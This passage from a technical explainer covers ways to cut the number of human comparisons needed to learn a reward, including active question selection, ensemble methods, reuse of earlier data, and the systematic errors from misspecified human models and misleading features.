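Suppose a team has 100 questions about the cup. In 99 of them, the two paths differ only in speed, by 1. In the other, they differ only in distance, also by 1. The determinant is the share of answers that go to speed questions times the share that go to the distance question. To maximize it, the team would ask the distance question half the time. Random selection would ask it 1% of the time, and would need about 50 times as many answers in total to learn the distance weight equally well.

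For d features, there is an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions (55 for ten features), however long the list of candidates is. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the largest squared error across the questions falls at least as fast as 1/n, up to constants. This is the familiar root-n law, and the design improves the constant.

Tests of the design used two public datasets of questions with several answers each. A program ranked the answers using a reward fitted to the preferences in the data. On one dataset, the design did as well with 150 questions as the best competing method did with 500. On the other, it did as well with 300 as the best competing method did with 1,000. In a purely synthetic experiment with rankings, the reduction was smaller, from 100 questions to 60.

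The formula leaves out the factor p(1 − p), because p depends on the unknown weights. It therefore overrates questions whose answers are nearly certain. If a feature has a weight of 1, a pair that differs by 10 in that feature contributes 25 times as much to the sum as a pair that differs by 2. But hardly anyone would pick the worse option in the first pair, so it provides only about 1% as much information as the second. The method also needs a known list of features, which a team training a neural network from scratch doesn't have.

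### Disagreement within an ensemble

A large neural network can represent too many rewards to list, so a common substitute is to train several networks from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the answers so far have determined the reward. A team can then look for the pair of responses on which the networks' predicted choice probabilities vary the most. In the table with the cautious and hurried weights, this variance ranks the four questions in the same order as information gain, and it is zero for identical options.

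Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested this method, which they call infomax, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They used an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, one of Google's smaller language models. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and infomax picked two to compare. A larger model simulated the labeller. They kept Gemini Nano fixed, so the experiment tested the choice of questions separately from any improvement in the responses.

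Infomax needed more questions than double Thompson sampling, which picks two networks from the ensemble at random and compares the responses they score highest.

| Response | Reward from network 1 | Reward from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 2 |

Infomax selects C and D for comparison because the networks' predictions for them differ most. But both networks score C and D below A and B, so comparing them won't help the program choose the best response. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the goal is an accurate reward everywhere or just good behaviour.

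The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier example where the larger cube was always red, every network might learn to favour red. Because the networks agreed, the team wouldn't ask the question that would expose the mistake. Random starting weights make such agreement less likely but can't rule it out.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that includes several of the same researchers. The team trained Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on 200,000 different prompts about topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, in batches of 64.

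1. The current language model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to one large reward model, predicts the choice for every pair. The method selects the pair with the highest variance in these predictions.
3. The labeller chooses the better response in each selected pair.
4. The method updates the reward model and the ensemble, then uses the reward model to improve the language model, which writes the responses for the next batch.

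One of the paper's prompts is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would give no information about the content. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The comparison method, which the paper calls offline, collects all its labels on responses from the original model, then trains a reward model once and uses it to improve the language model. It needed more than 200,000 labels to reach the performance that the new method reached with 20,000. If comparing two long answers takes a minute, the new method reduces the human work from about 3,300 hours to 330.

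However, the labeller was a program, not a person. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model trained on real human feedback. The program gave each response a reward and sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry model, which is the same model the learning method assumes. With real people, the method might use its questions on pairs where their answers are inconsistent.

Performance here means the win rate, the average probability that the labeller prefers the trained model's response to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. The labeller is the same program that provided the training labels, so a high win rate shows that the language model has learned to produce responses that this program prefers. It doesn't measure the error of the learned reward. Since all the questions are about responses from the current language model, the reward model may be unreliable on other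 responses, a problem that also arose in the earlier maze experiment.

Other teams would also find it hard to check the result, because the prompts are internal to Google and the paper is explicitly not meant to give enough detail to reproduce the work.

### Better questions or a better model to ask about

Besides asking different questions, the new method improves the language model after every batch, so the labeller compares better and better responses. The offline method only collects labels on responses from the original model, which may rarely write any as good as those the final model should write.

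The paper includes an intermediate version that, like the full method, updates everything after each batch, but picks two of the sixteen responses at random. Its gain over the offline method comes mainly from online updating, and the full method's further gain comes mainly from choosing the questions. The paper plots the win rates of all the versions but states the tenfold saving only for the full method, so this figure does not mean that well-chosen questions are ten times as informative as random ones.

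Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. Online updating could not have produced the same gain without this change.

The online versions also train the language model on more data per label. They use eight ordered pairs of responses for each label, four of them from a prompt that no one labelled, while the offline method uses two. Some of the saving in human answers may therefore come from additional computation, which is worthwhile when labels are expensive but doesn't make the answers more informative.

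### The thousandfold projection

The paper also projects that one million labels with the new method would match one billion with the offline one. It fits each method's win rate with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method. The exponent b determines how fast the shortfall from a perfect win rate shrinks. If both methods reach the same win rate, their shortfalls are equal, and taking logarithms gives

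log n(offline) = (b(new)/b(offline)) × log n(new) + a constant

The two claimed savings therefore determine the ratio of the exponents. From the first claim to the second, the new method's labels increase from 20,000 to a million, a factor of 50, while the number of offline labels needed to match it increases from 200,000 to a billion, a factor of 5,000. The ratio is log 5,000/log 50, or about 2.2. So if the offline method needed 100 times as many labels to halve its shortfall, the new method would need about eight times as many.

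Small changes to this ratio have a large effect on the projection.

| Ratio of exponents | Projected saving at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10-fold |
| 1.8 | 230-fold |
| 2.2 | about 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | 3,500-fold |

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection extends the new method's curve to at least five times as many labels as the experiment could provide, and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many.

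The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. But on some prompts, such as the one about drinking water, the original model may already give the best possible answer. The preference probability on those prompts then stays near 50% no matter how many labels the project collects, which keeps the average below 100%. The real curves must therefore flatten at some point, but the fit can't be used to tell where.

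The advantage could grow. If the original model writes an excellent response only once in 100,000 attempts, the offline method will hardly ever get a label on one, whereas online updating makes such responses more common during training. Most of the growth would then come from the updating, since well-chosen questions alone save only a constant factor in the two-feature example. The tenfold saving was measured with a simulated labeller, but the thousandfold saving is still a hypothesis because nobody has tested that range.

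### Deciding which prompts need a person

Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work achieved twofold to fivefold gains on a much narrower range of prompts. Their own method still requests a label for every prompt. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) saves labels by skipping prompts on which the members of an ensemble already agree.

For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses, and every network in the ensemble votes for the best one. The method measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes, −Σ v log v, where v is the share of votes for each response. With ten networks, the entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses, and 2.3 if each picks a different one. In every batch, an automatic threshold separates the prompts with high disagreement from those with low disagreement. The labeller handles the high-disagreement prompts, and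 the ensemble labels the rest. The ensemble's labels help train the language model, but the ensemble never trains on them, since that could reinforce its mistakes.

The table compares AERO with two other methods that keep updating the language model. Online DPO labels two randomly sampled responses per prompt, and SEA also uses an ensemble to choose its questions. The scores are length-adjusted win rates according to an outside language model, with the number of labels in brackets.

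| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA to reach an equal or better score, and about half as many as online DPO. But the results are noisy. In a single run with the Qwen model, AERO scored 16.2% after 19,400 labels, higher than its average score at the end. The results for the largest model also come from a single run.

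To test whether the choice of prompts matters, Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with a version that sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but picked them at random. On the smallest model, AERO had a higher average win rate at every number of labels that both versions reached, so the benefit came from asking about the right prompts and not merely from asking less often.

The labeller was again a program, and this one always chose the response with the higher reward, which makes one part of the design hard to evaluate. AERO discards pairs for which the networks' average uncertainty is high, roughly those with a predicted probability between 29% and 71%, because the answers might be unreliable. This labeller's answers were always reliable, and the filter made only a small difference. It could help more with real people, or it could remove the near-ties that are most useful for measuring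 reward gaps.

### What saving to plan for

A project that already updates its model as labels arrive can reasonably assume that better questions will cut the number of labels it needs by a factor of two or three, rather than another factor of ten, until a pilot shows otherwise. In the pilot, the team can choose half of the questions actively and half at random, train a reward function on each half, and compare the behaviour each one produces.

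The team also needs a separate set of random questions for testing, because actively chosen pairs are unusually hard to predict. A reward function that gets 60% of them right might get 75% right on ordinary pairs. If the pilot uses real people, it should also repeat some of the chosen questions. If the same person often reverses her answers, the method is choosing pairs she can't tell apart, and the team should use a rule that favours clearer differences.

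## Use earlier data and pretrained models to need fewer signals

A project can also ask people fewer questions by starting from existing data, such as the robot's past runs, comparisons from other tasks, or the preferences of earlier users. On simulated robot-arm tasks, researchers have reported using six to twenty times fewer comparisons this way. In most of these experiments, a program that made no mistakes gave the answers, so the savings with real people may be smaller.

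### From 900 comparisons to 50

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and their method nearly matched training on the true reward. They collected 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. In Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons worked better than the true reward because people favoured any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level. With a simulated labeller, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or nearly match the true reward in two of the games. For the backflip, the researchers made about 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

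They saw little to gain from reducing these numbers further, because 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for one game cost about $25. That reasoning works for hired labellers, but someone who has just bought a robot arm won't answer 5,000 questions about it.

Three later methods reduced the number of signals needed. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made better use of the robot's own experience. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used the reward model's predicted answers to questions that nobody had answered. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) trained the reward model on related tasks first. The table compares the methods on the tasks they share. The window and sweeping tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

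| Task | Method | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | Original method, 2017 | 900 | The authors |
| Backflip | PEBBLE | 50 | The authors |
| Opening a window | PEBBLE | 2,500 | Error-free program |
| Opening a window | SURF | 400 | Error-free program |
| Sweeping a block into a hole | PEBBLE | 50,000 | Error-free program |
| Sweeping a block into a hole | Few-shot | 2,500 | Error-free program |

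The backflip is the only one of these tasks where people made the comparisons for both methods. It has no true reward, so the evidence is videos of the robots. The counts are budgets that researchers chose, and they may be larger than necessary. Hejna and Sadigh divided the largest budget PEBBLE had used on each task by 20. PEBBLE failed with the smaller budget, but the tests don't show how many comparisons it needs. The few-shot method did nearly as well on three tasks with half its budget, so it may save even more comparisons than the table suggests.

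### Reusing the robot's own experience

The algorithms in the 2017 study learned from recent experience and then discarded it, because the old rewards became wrong as the reward model changed. PEBBLE keeps all past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes, so every answer changes what the arm learns from thousands of old moves. Suppose the reward model first gives the cup's short path a reward of 4, and the person's next answers lower the estimate to 1.6. Without the recalculation, the arm would keep learning from the stored 4.

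This mainly reduces how much the robot has to practise, but it also reduces how many answers the person has to give. A robot that improves faster soon produces behaviour worth comparing, so the person judges fewer clips of it flailing around.

PEBBLE also has the robot explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase, the robot earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, as measured by the distance to the k-th nearest one. The first clips then show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. In a test on a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further.

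PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks, using 1,400 answers from an error-free program. An updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward baseline, even with up to 2,100 answers. People can also correct a badly written reward. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's built-in reward got top scores while walking on one leg, and 200 human answers taught it to use both.

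Reusing a program's past experience is safer than reusing people's past feedback. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the ball in play endlessly. The early comparisons hadn't covered the situations that the program reached later in training.

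### Guessing the missing answers

A robot's past runs contain far more pairs of clips than anyone can compare. For some of these pairs, SURF uses the current reward model to predict which clip the labeller would prefer. If the predicted probability is above a threshold of 99% or 99.9%, SURF trains on the prediction as if the labeller had given it. It also cuts slightly shorter clips out of each labelled pair and gives them the same label, since a person's preference is unlikely to change if a clip starts a moment later.

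Many settings of a neural network can fit the same 100 answers. The guesses help by favouring settings that rank the robot's other behaviour clearly and consistently, though the guesses contain no new information about what the person wants. In a walking task, the benefit was largest with only 50 or 100 real answers.

The error-free labelling program matters here because it lets the learned reward gaps grow until most predictions pass the threshold. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% prediction requires a gap of 4.6, and a 99.9% prediction requires 6.9. The largest gap between the three paths for the cup is 1.4, so a reward model that had learned the person's rewards exactly would never reach the threshold for guessing. Lowering the threshold for real people would allow more wrong guesses, and performance in the walking task already dropped with a 95% threshold.

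Confident guesses can also reinforce a mistake. A reward model that has learned to score red cubes higher would label thousands of new pairs by colour with high confidence.

### Learning from related tasks

To open a door, a window or a drawer, a robot arm has to reach the object, make contact and move it in the right direction. A reward model that has already learned this from other tasks only needs to learn what is different about the door.

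Hejna and Sadigh use a technique called MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) to find good starting weights ψ for the network. It minimises

Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the set of comparisons for earlier task i, L is the error in predicting them, and α is the size of a training step. The expression in brackets is the network after one step of training on that task. The method therefore looks for weights that may predict poorly at first but predict well after a little training on any of the tasks. For a new task, the program starts from these weights and adapts them to the new answers. After each further batch of answers, it returns to the same starting weights and adapts them again to all the answers so far.

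They trained on ten kinds of task and tested on six others with a simulated labeller. The robot's success rate was near 100% on almost all of the test tasks, but it was worse at pressing a button than a robot trained with the true reward.

One person who knew the benchmarks well then answered the questions. The budgets were 36 comparisons for moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 for reaching with a two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. PEBBLE couldn't learn to close the window from this person's answers. Many of the questions chosen by ensemble disagreement showed two clips that looked identical, so the researchers let the person skip questions and chose half of the window and door questions at random.

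Four people also taught the reaching task with 48 comparisons each. The few-shot method did better than PEBBLE for all of them, but its performance began to decline when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

On a real robot arm, the method did better than PEBBLE but not well enough to be useful. In a reaching task, it stopped about 6 centimetres from the goal on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. The researchers defined success as stopping within 2.5 centimetres of the goal. Programs supplied the answers for this test too.

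### Counts since 2025

Recent robot studies still rely on error-free programs for feedback. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) observes that most studies of preference learning in robotics use the true reward in place of people because people cost too much. *SENIOR* (2025), which combines better questions with better exploration, describes results from an error-free program as an upper limit on performance.

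*PAWS* (2026) uses budgets of 50 and 500 comparisons on Meta-World, far below PEBBLE's, but it may need fewer because its version of the task is easier. The robot in *PAWS* can observe the target position, whereas Hejna and Sadigh hid it, so their robot had to learn it from the answers.

More answers also don't always help. *PAWS* reports results for DPPO, a 2023 method that trains the policy directly on comparisons without learning a reward. Its average success rate across ten tasks was 12.7% with 50 comparisons and 13.7% with 500, so the number of comparisons wasn't what limited it. DPPO was one of the weaker methods in the study, so these figures don't show how well the best method can do with 50 comparisons.

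*PrefO2O* (2026) aims to transfer preferences to new tasks without any new comparisons. Hwang and colleagues also used none for their fourth task, though the resulting reward wasn't very accurate. Another option is to collect ratings instead of comparisons. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, report that learning from ratings matched or outperformed comparison-based methods on simulated robots.

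### Placing a new person among earlier ones

The same idea works for people. If thousands of users have already compared responses from a language model, a new user probably resembles some of them. *LoRe* (Bose and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of shared reward functions from the earlier users and describes each person as a mixture of them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes the model as

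P(person u prefers the first response) = σ(Δᵀ V wᵤ)

Here σ is the logistic function. A pretrained reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, and Δ is the difference between the two lists. Each column of V is one shared reward function, and wᵤ holds the person's weight on each column. The earlier users' answers determine V, so a new person's answers only have to determine wᵤ.

This greatly reduces the number of unknowns. The earlier formula for random comparisons and weak preferences gives about 94,000 answers to order 90% of pairs correctly with 2,048 numbers per response, and about 320 with eight shared rewards. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used eight shared rewards for LoRe and sixteen for PReF, a similar method.

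Even 320 answers are too many for most users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PReF, reports that about ten answers were enough to personalise responses. In a study with people, the personalised responses won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default ones. This win rate doesn't measure how accurately PReF learned each person's reward. Ten answers carry at most ten bits, which is enough to pick one of about a thousand types of person but not to measure eight weights precisely.

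*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty. A neural network takes a new person's few answers and outputs a probability distribution over that person's weights instead of a single estimate. One of the paper's three test datasets, PersonalLLM, simulates each person as a random mixture of existing reward models, so the assumption that everyone is a mixture of a few rewards is true there by construction.

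A real person's reward may not be a mixture of the shared rewards. Suppose the earlier users of the cup-carrying arm were all mixtures of the cautious weights (1, −1, 3) and the hurried weights (3, −1, 1). For a new person who is also such a mixture, the arm has to learn one number instead of three. But someone with a dog may want the cup carried high, with weights of (1, 1, 3). Every mixture has a weight of −1 on height, and LoRe doesn't allow negative amounts of a shared reward, so no mixture fits this person. The closest one is the cautious weights, 35° away. If all three features vary equally between options, the arm will put about 20% of random pairs in the wrong order, however many questions the person answers. If few users have dogs, these errors would barely lower the average accuracy over all users, so they would be easy to miss.

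### Answers from a language model

A pretrained model can also replace the labeller. A language model picks the better of two responses, following instructions about what makes a good one. For robots, a model that takes images as input can judge pictures of the behaviour. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) extends this to whole lists of trajectories.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared two language models trained to summarise text, one on human preferences and the other on preferences from PaLM 2, a Google language model. People judged each model's summaries against those of a model that had received neither kind of training. They preferred the summaries from the model trained on human preferences 73% of the time and those from the model trained on PaLM 2's preferences 71% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

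A language model can replace most of the human labels when the standard is widely shared, such as what makes a good summary. It is much less useful for learning how one particular person weighs speed against distance from hot coffee. The model can estimate what most people would want, so its answers are a reasonable starting point that the person's own answers can correct.

### The bill for the earlier answers

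Counting only the new person's answers leaves out other signals that all these methods use. Hejna and Sadigh used ten kinds of task with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons in total. The sweeping task then needed 47,500 fewer comparisons. If every comparison took the same effort, the savings would exceed the initial 1.5 million after 32 such tasks. At four seconds per comparison, people would need about 1,700 hours to answer those 1.5 million.

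In the experiment, these comparisons took almost no human effort because the earlier tasks had known rewards, so a program could generate the answers. A project without known rewards would have to pay people for answers or reuse ones it already has. It may likewise need to collect or reuse the trajectories and sentences that teach a system what comments mean, or the human text and ratings behind a language model's labels.

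### What a wrong prior costs

Earlier data act as a prior, and if that prior doesn't fit a new user, her answers have to overcome it. Suppose the arm's earlier users were hospital patients, nearly all cautious, and the company now sells the arm to cafés. There are only two candidate sets of weights, cautious and hurried, and each new user chooses between the low path and the short one. A cautious user picks the low path 80% of the time and a hurried user picks it 31% of the time.

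Each answer multiplies the odds between the two candidates by the ratio of these probabilities. "Low" multiplies the odds of cautious by 2.6, and "short" multiplies them by 0.29. On average, each answer raises the natural logarithm of the odds for the right candidate by 0.52 if the person is cautious and 0.57 if the person is hurried. For the arm to be 95% sure of the right weights, those odds have to reach 19 to 1, a logarithm of 2.94. The number of answers needed is roughly the gap between the current log odds and 2.94, divided by the average increase per answer.

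| Prior probability of cautious | Answers needed from a cautious person | Answers needed from a hurried person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 99% | 0 | 13 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 17 |

With the 99% prior, a cautious person has to give about six fewer answers, but a hurried person has to give about eight more. The company would therefore need fewer answers in total if it ignored the hospital data when more than about 40% of the café customers are hurried. If the prior gives the hurried weights a probability of zero, no number of answers can correct it.

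In practice, the 99% prior could cause a worse problem than extra questions. An arm that stops asking when it is 95% sure would already be past that threshold, so it would ask nothing and treat every hurried customer as cautious. With the prior limited to 90%, a cautious customer would have to answer only one or two questions, and a hurried one would have a chance to disagree.

Hejna and Sadigh saw a mild case of this problem when a person taught the arm to close a door. The reward model had learned from earlier tasks to favour grasping objects, so it rewarded the arm for grasping the handle first. PEBBLE had no such prior and made some progress by slamming the arm into the door. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better than adapting when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

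A project can check the prior by first asking a few questions on which earlier users mostly agreed. A cautious person would choose the short path in three similar questions in a row less than 1% of the time, compared with 33% for a hurried person. If a user chooses the short path all three times, the arm should return to an even prior and keep asking.

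## Find the errors that more feedback does not remove

Enough answers can usually correct a misleading prior. Other errors don't shrink as a project collects more answers, because each new answer has the same flaw as the last. A team that mistakes such an error for a shortage of data will pay for more feedback that won't reduce it.

### A part that shrinks and a part that stays

Suppose the error of a learned reward after n signals is 2/√n + 0.1. The 2/√n term comes from random variation in people's answers, and the 0.1 comes from something systematic, such as a feature that the model lacks.

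| Signals | Random part | Fixed part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.102 |

Going from 100 signals to 400 removes a third of the error, but going from 10,000 to 40,000 removes only 8%. The error never falls below 0.1, the fixed part that more feedback does not remove. Beyond 400 signals, removing that part would reduce the error more than unlimited feedback would.

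Adding the two parts slightly overstates the typical error, because random errors aren't always in the same direction as the systematic one. If the two are independent, the typical error after 100 signals is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22, but more signals still can't reduce it below 0.1.

### A wrong model of the person

Every learning method assumes a rule linking people's rewards to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes in this rule are harmless when demonstrations are unlimited. If a project only needs the best behaviour, the action-by-action model of a noisily optimal person can be wrong in many ways and still identify the best actions, as long as the person takes them more often than any others in every state. If the project needs the correct order of all policies, the only harmless mistake is a wrong value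 of β, the person's carefulness, which changes only the scale of the rewards. For a model that assumes perfect demonstrations, no mistake is harmless.

In the cup example, suppose the person is distracted and takes the low path 40% of the time instead of 52%, the short one 25% instead of 13%, and the wide one 35% as before. The method infers that the low path is better than the wide one by 0.13 instead of 0.4, but it still ranks the low path first. If she takes the wide path most often out of habit, the method ranks that one first, which gives a regret of 0.4, and more demonstrations would only increase its confidence in that ranking.

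*Human irrationality* (2021) uses simulations to compare a method that is given a person's bias with one that always assumes the person is noisily optimal. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a person in a grid looks at most four steps ahead, so she heads for a reward at the bottom without noticing the one at the top. A method that assumes she considered both infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

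The remedy is to model how the labeller behaves, but ordinary demonstrations may not be enough to do that. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a program can't learn both a person's reward and her way of acting from one dataset just by preferring simple explanations. A project can instead give her tasks with a known goal, such as moving the cup to a marked spot as fast as possible, and record how she departs from the best path. This takes up her time without revealing anything about her own reward. Some biases are easier to deal with. If she tends to pick the clip on the left, showing each clip on a random side keeps her habit from consistently favouring either clip.

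If the choice model is wrong, its predicted frequencies won't match the actual ones. For example, if the learned reward gives a 73% probability to each of 100 unseen answers and 95 of them turn out as predicted, the choice model doesn't describe the person giving feedback well. The model may also be wrong if the person's demonstrations and comparisons lead to clearly different rewards.

### How much a small mistake matters

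No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one.

In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering at any angle, people could behave almost exactly as the assumed model predicts and still cause a squared error in the reward weights of more than half the largest possible. This holds for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. The proof constructs such behaviour by changing the probabilities of the observed actions and almost nothing else. A real person would have to favour, for example, an angle of 31.7° while avoiding 31.6° and 31.8°, so Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

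The reassuring result is a bound:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to the probability the model gives it. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the weights change. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that an action that becomes less likely as a weight increases can't become more likely again as the weight increases further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

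The researchers also collected demonstrations of the spacecraft-landing game from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then combined it in increasing proportions with the assumed model of a near-optimal pilot. As the imitator's share grew, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell, and there was no sign that a small mistake in the model caused a large error in the reward.

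In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that any error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed workings of the environment, however small, can lead to a STARC distance of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That corresponds to an angle of 60° between the true reward and the learned one.

The earlier choice between two routes shows how this can happen. The direct route over the laptop earns 6, and the route through the waypoint earns 10 on arrival. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.91 but the method assumes 0.90. One reward that fits her demonstrations has a potential of 1,000 at the waypoint, so the arm gains 900 on reaching it and loses 1,000 on leaving, one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the discounted loss is also 900, and the two cancel. With 0.91, the discounted loss is 910, and the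 total for the waypoint route falls from 9.1 to −0.9. An arm that uses this reward with the correct discount factor therefore takes the direct route and carries the coffee over the laptop.

This failure requires the learned reward to include an enormous potential function. A penalty on large weights would discourage such a function, and a reward built from a few features might not be able to represent it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the unknown reward was a single number, so this kind of shaping was impossible.

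Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' reassuring bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward, and that a small difference in weights can reverse the order of policies. The bound can also be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it guarantees only that the divergence is at most 8.9, while a model that assumed completely random actions would have a divergence of at most 1.4.

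The optimistic result is therefore the better guide for a reward with three known features. For a neural network that scores raw states, a team can use extra computing time, but no human time, to relearn the reward with several discount factors and check whether the best behaviour changes.

### Misleading and missing features

A learned reward can also rely on the wrong feature even when the model of the person is correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simulated robot tasks. The researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert program's actions with random ones to produce runs of varying quality. A program with access to the true reward then compared every pair of runs. The researchers trained a small neural network on these comparisons and used its rewards to train a policy.

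| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success of the policy | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reaching a target | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding a patient | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

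In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Joint speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training runs, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The policy then reached speeds high enough to make spinning worthwhile under the learned reward, despite the small weight. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every training run. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth, so the robot moved it past the patient's face and behind the head.

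Under the reward learned from 52,326 comparisons, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4, so poor training of the policy doesn't explain these results.

More comparisons helped considerably in the feeding task, so this kind of failure isn't always permanent. In a task with a simulated running robot, where the true reward depends mainly on speed, the learned reward was roughly right with at least 7,140 comparisons.

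Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when the model lacks a feature. When the network in the feeding task couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and its success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the network could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot could do the task without this information even though the network needed it to learn the reward.

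Accuracy on unseen pairs did not reveal the spinning arm. A better check is to show a person one run of the trained policy and one good demonstration. If she prefers the demonstration but the learned reward scores the policy's run higher, the reward is wrong. If the reward also scores the demonstration higher, the policy needs more training. Pairs that the model represents as almost identical can also reveal a missing feature, if she gives the same firm answer on them every time.

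The easiest remedy is to remove irrelevant inputs, which greatly improved results on the reaching task, but someone has to know which inputs are irrelevant. It didn't help with the feeding task because the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was also relevant. Asking people for their reasons, as in the method of Hwang and colleagues, can identify the right feature without a list of irrelevant inputs, but it takes more of their time. A third option is to create clips that break the pattern, such as one with the spoon behind the head, but this requires someone who already suspects the problem.

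### When people disagree

Everything so far assumes that the answers all reflect one true reward. When OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed with one another about 77%.

An agreement rate of 73% has two possible explanations. Everyone may share the same reward and choose the better response 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Or everyone may be perfectly consistent, with 84% of people on one side of each question and 16% on the other. Asking people the same questions again, after they have forgotten their first answers, would distinguish the two cases. They would repeat their own answers 73% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

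Suppose half of the cup arm's users have the cautious weights (1, −1, 3), half have the hurried weights (3, −1, 1), and the project pools their answers.

| Comparison | Cautious | Hurried | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low path over short | 80% | 31% | 56% |
| Wide path over short | 73% | 31% | 52% |
| Low path over wide | 60% | 50% | 55% |

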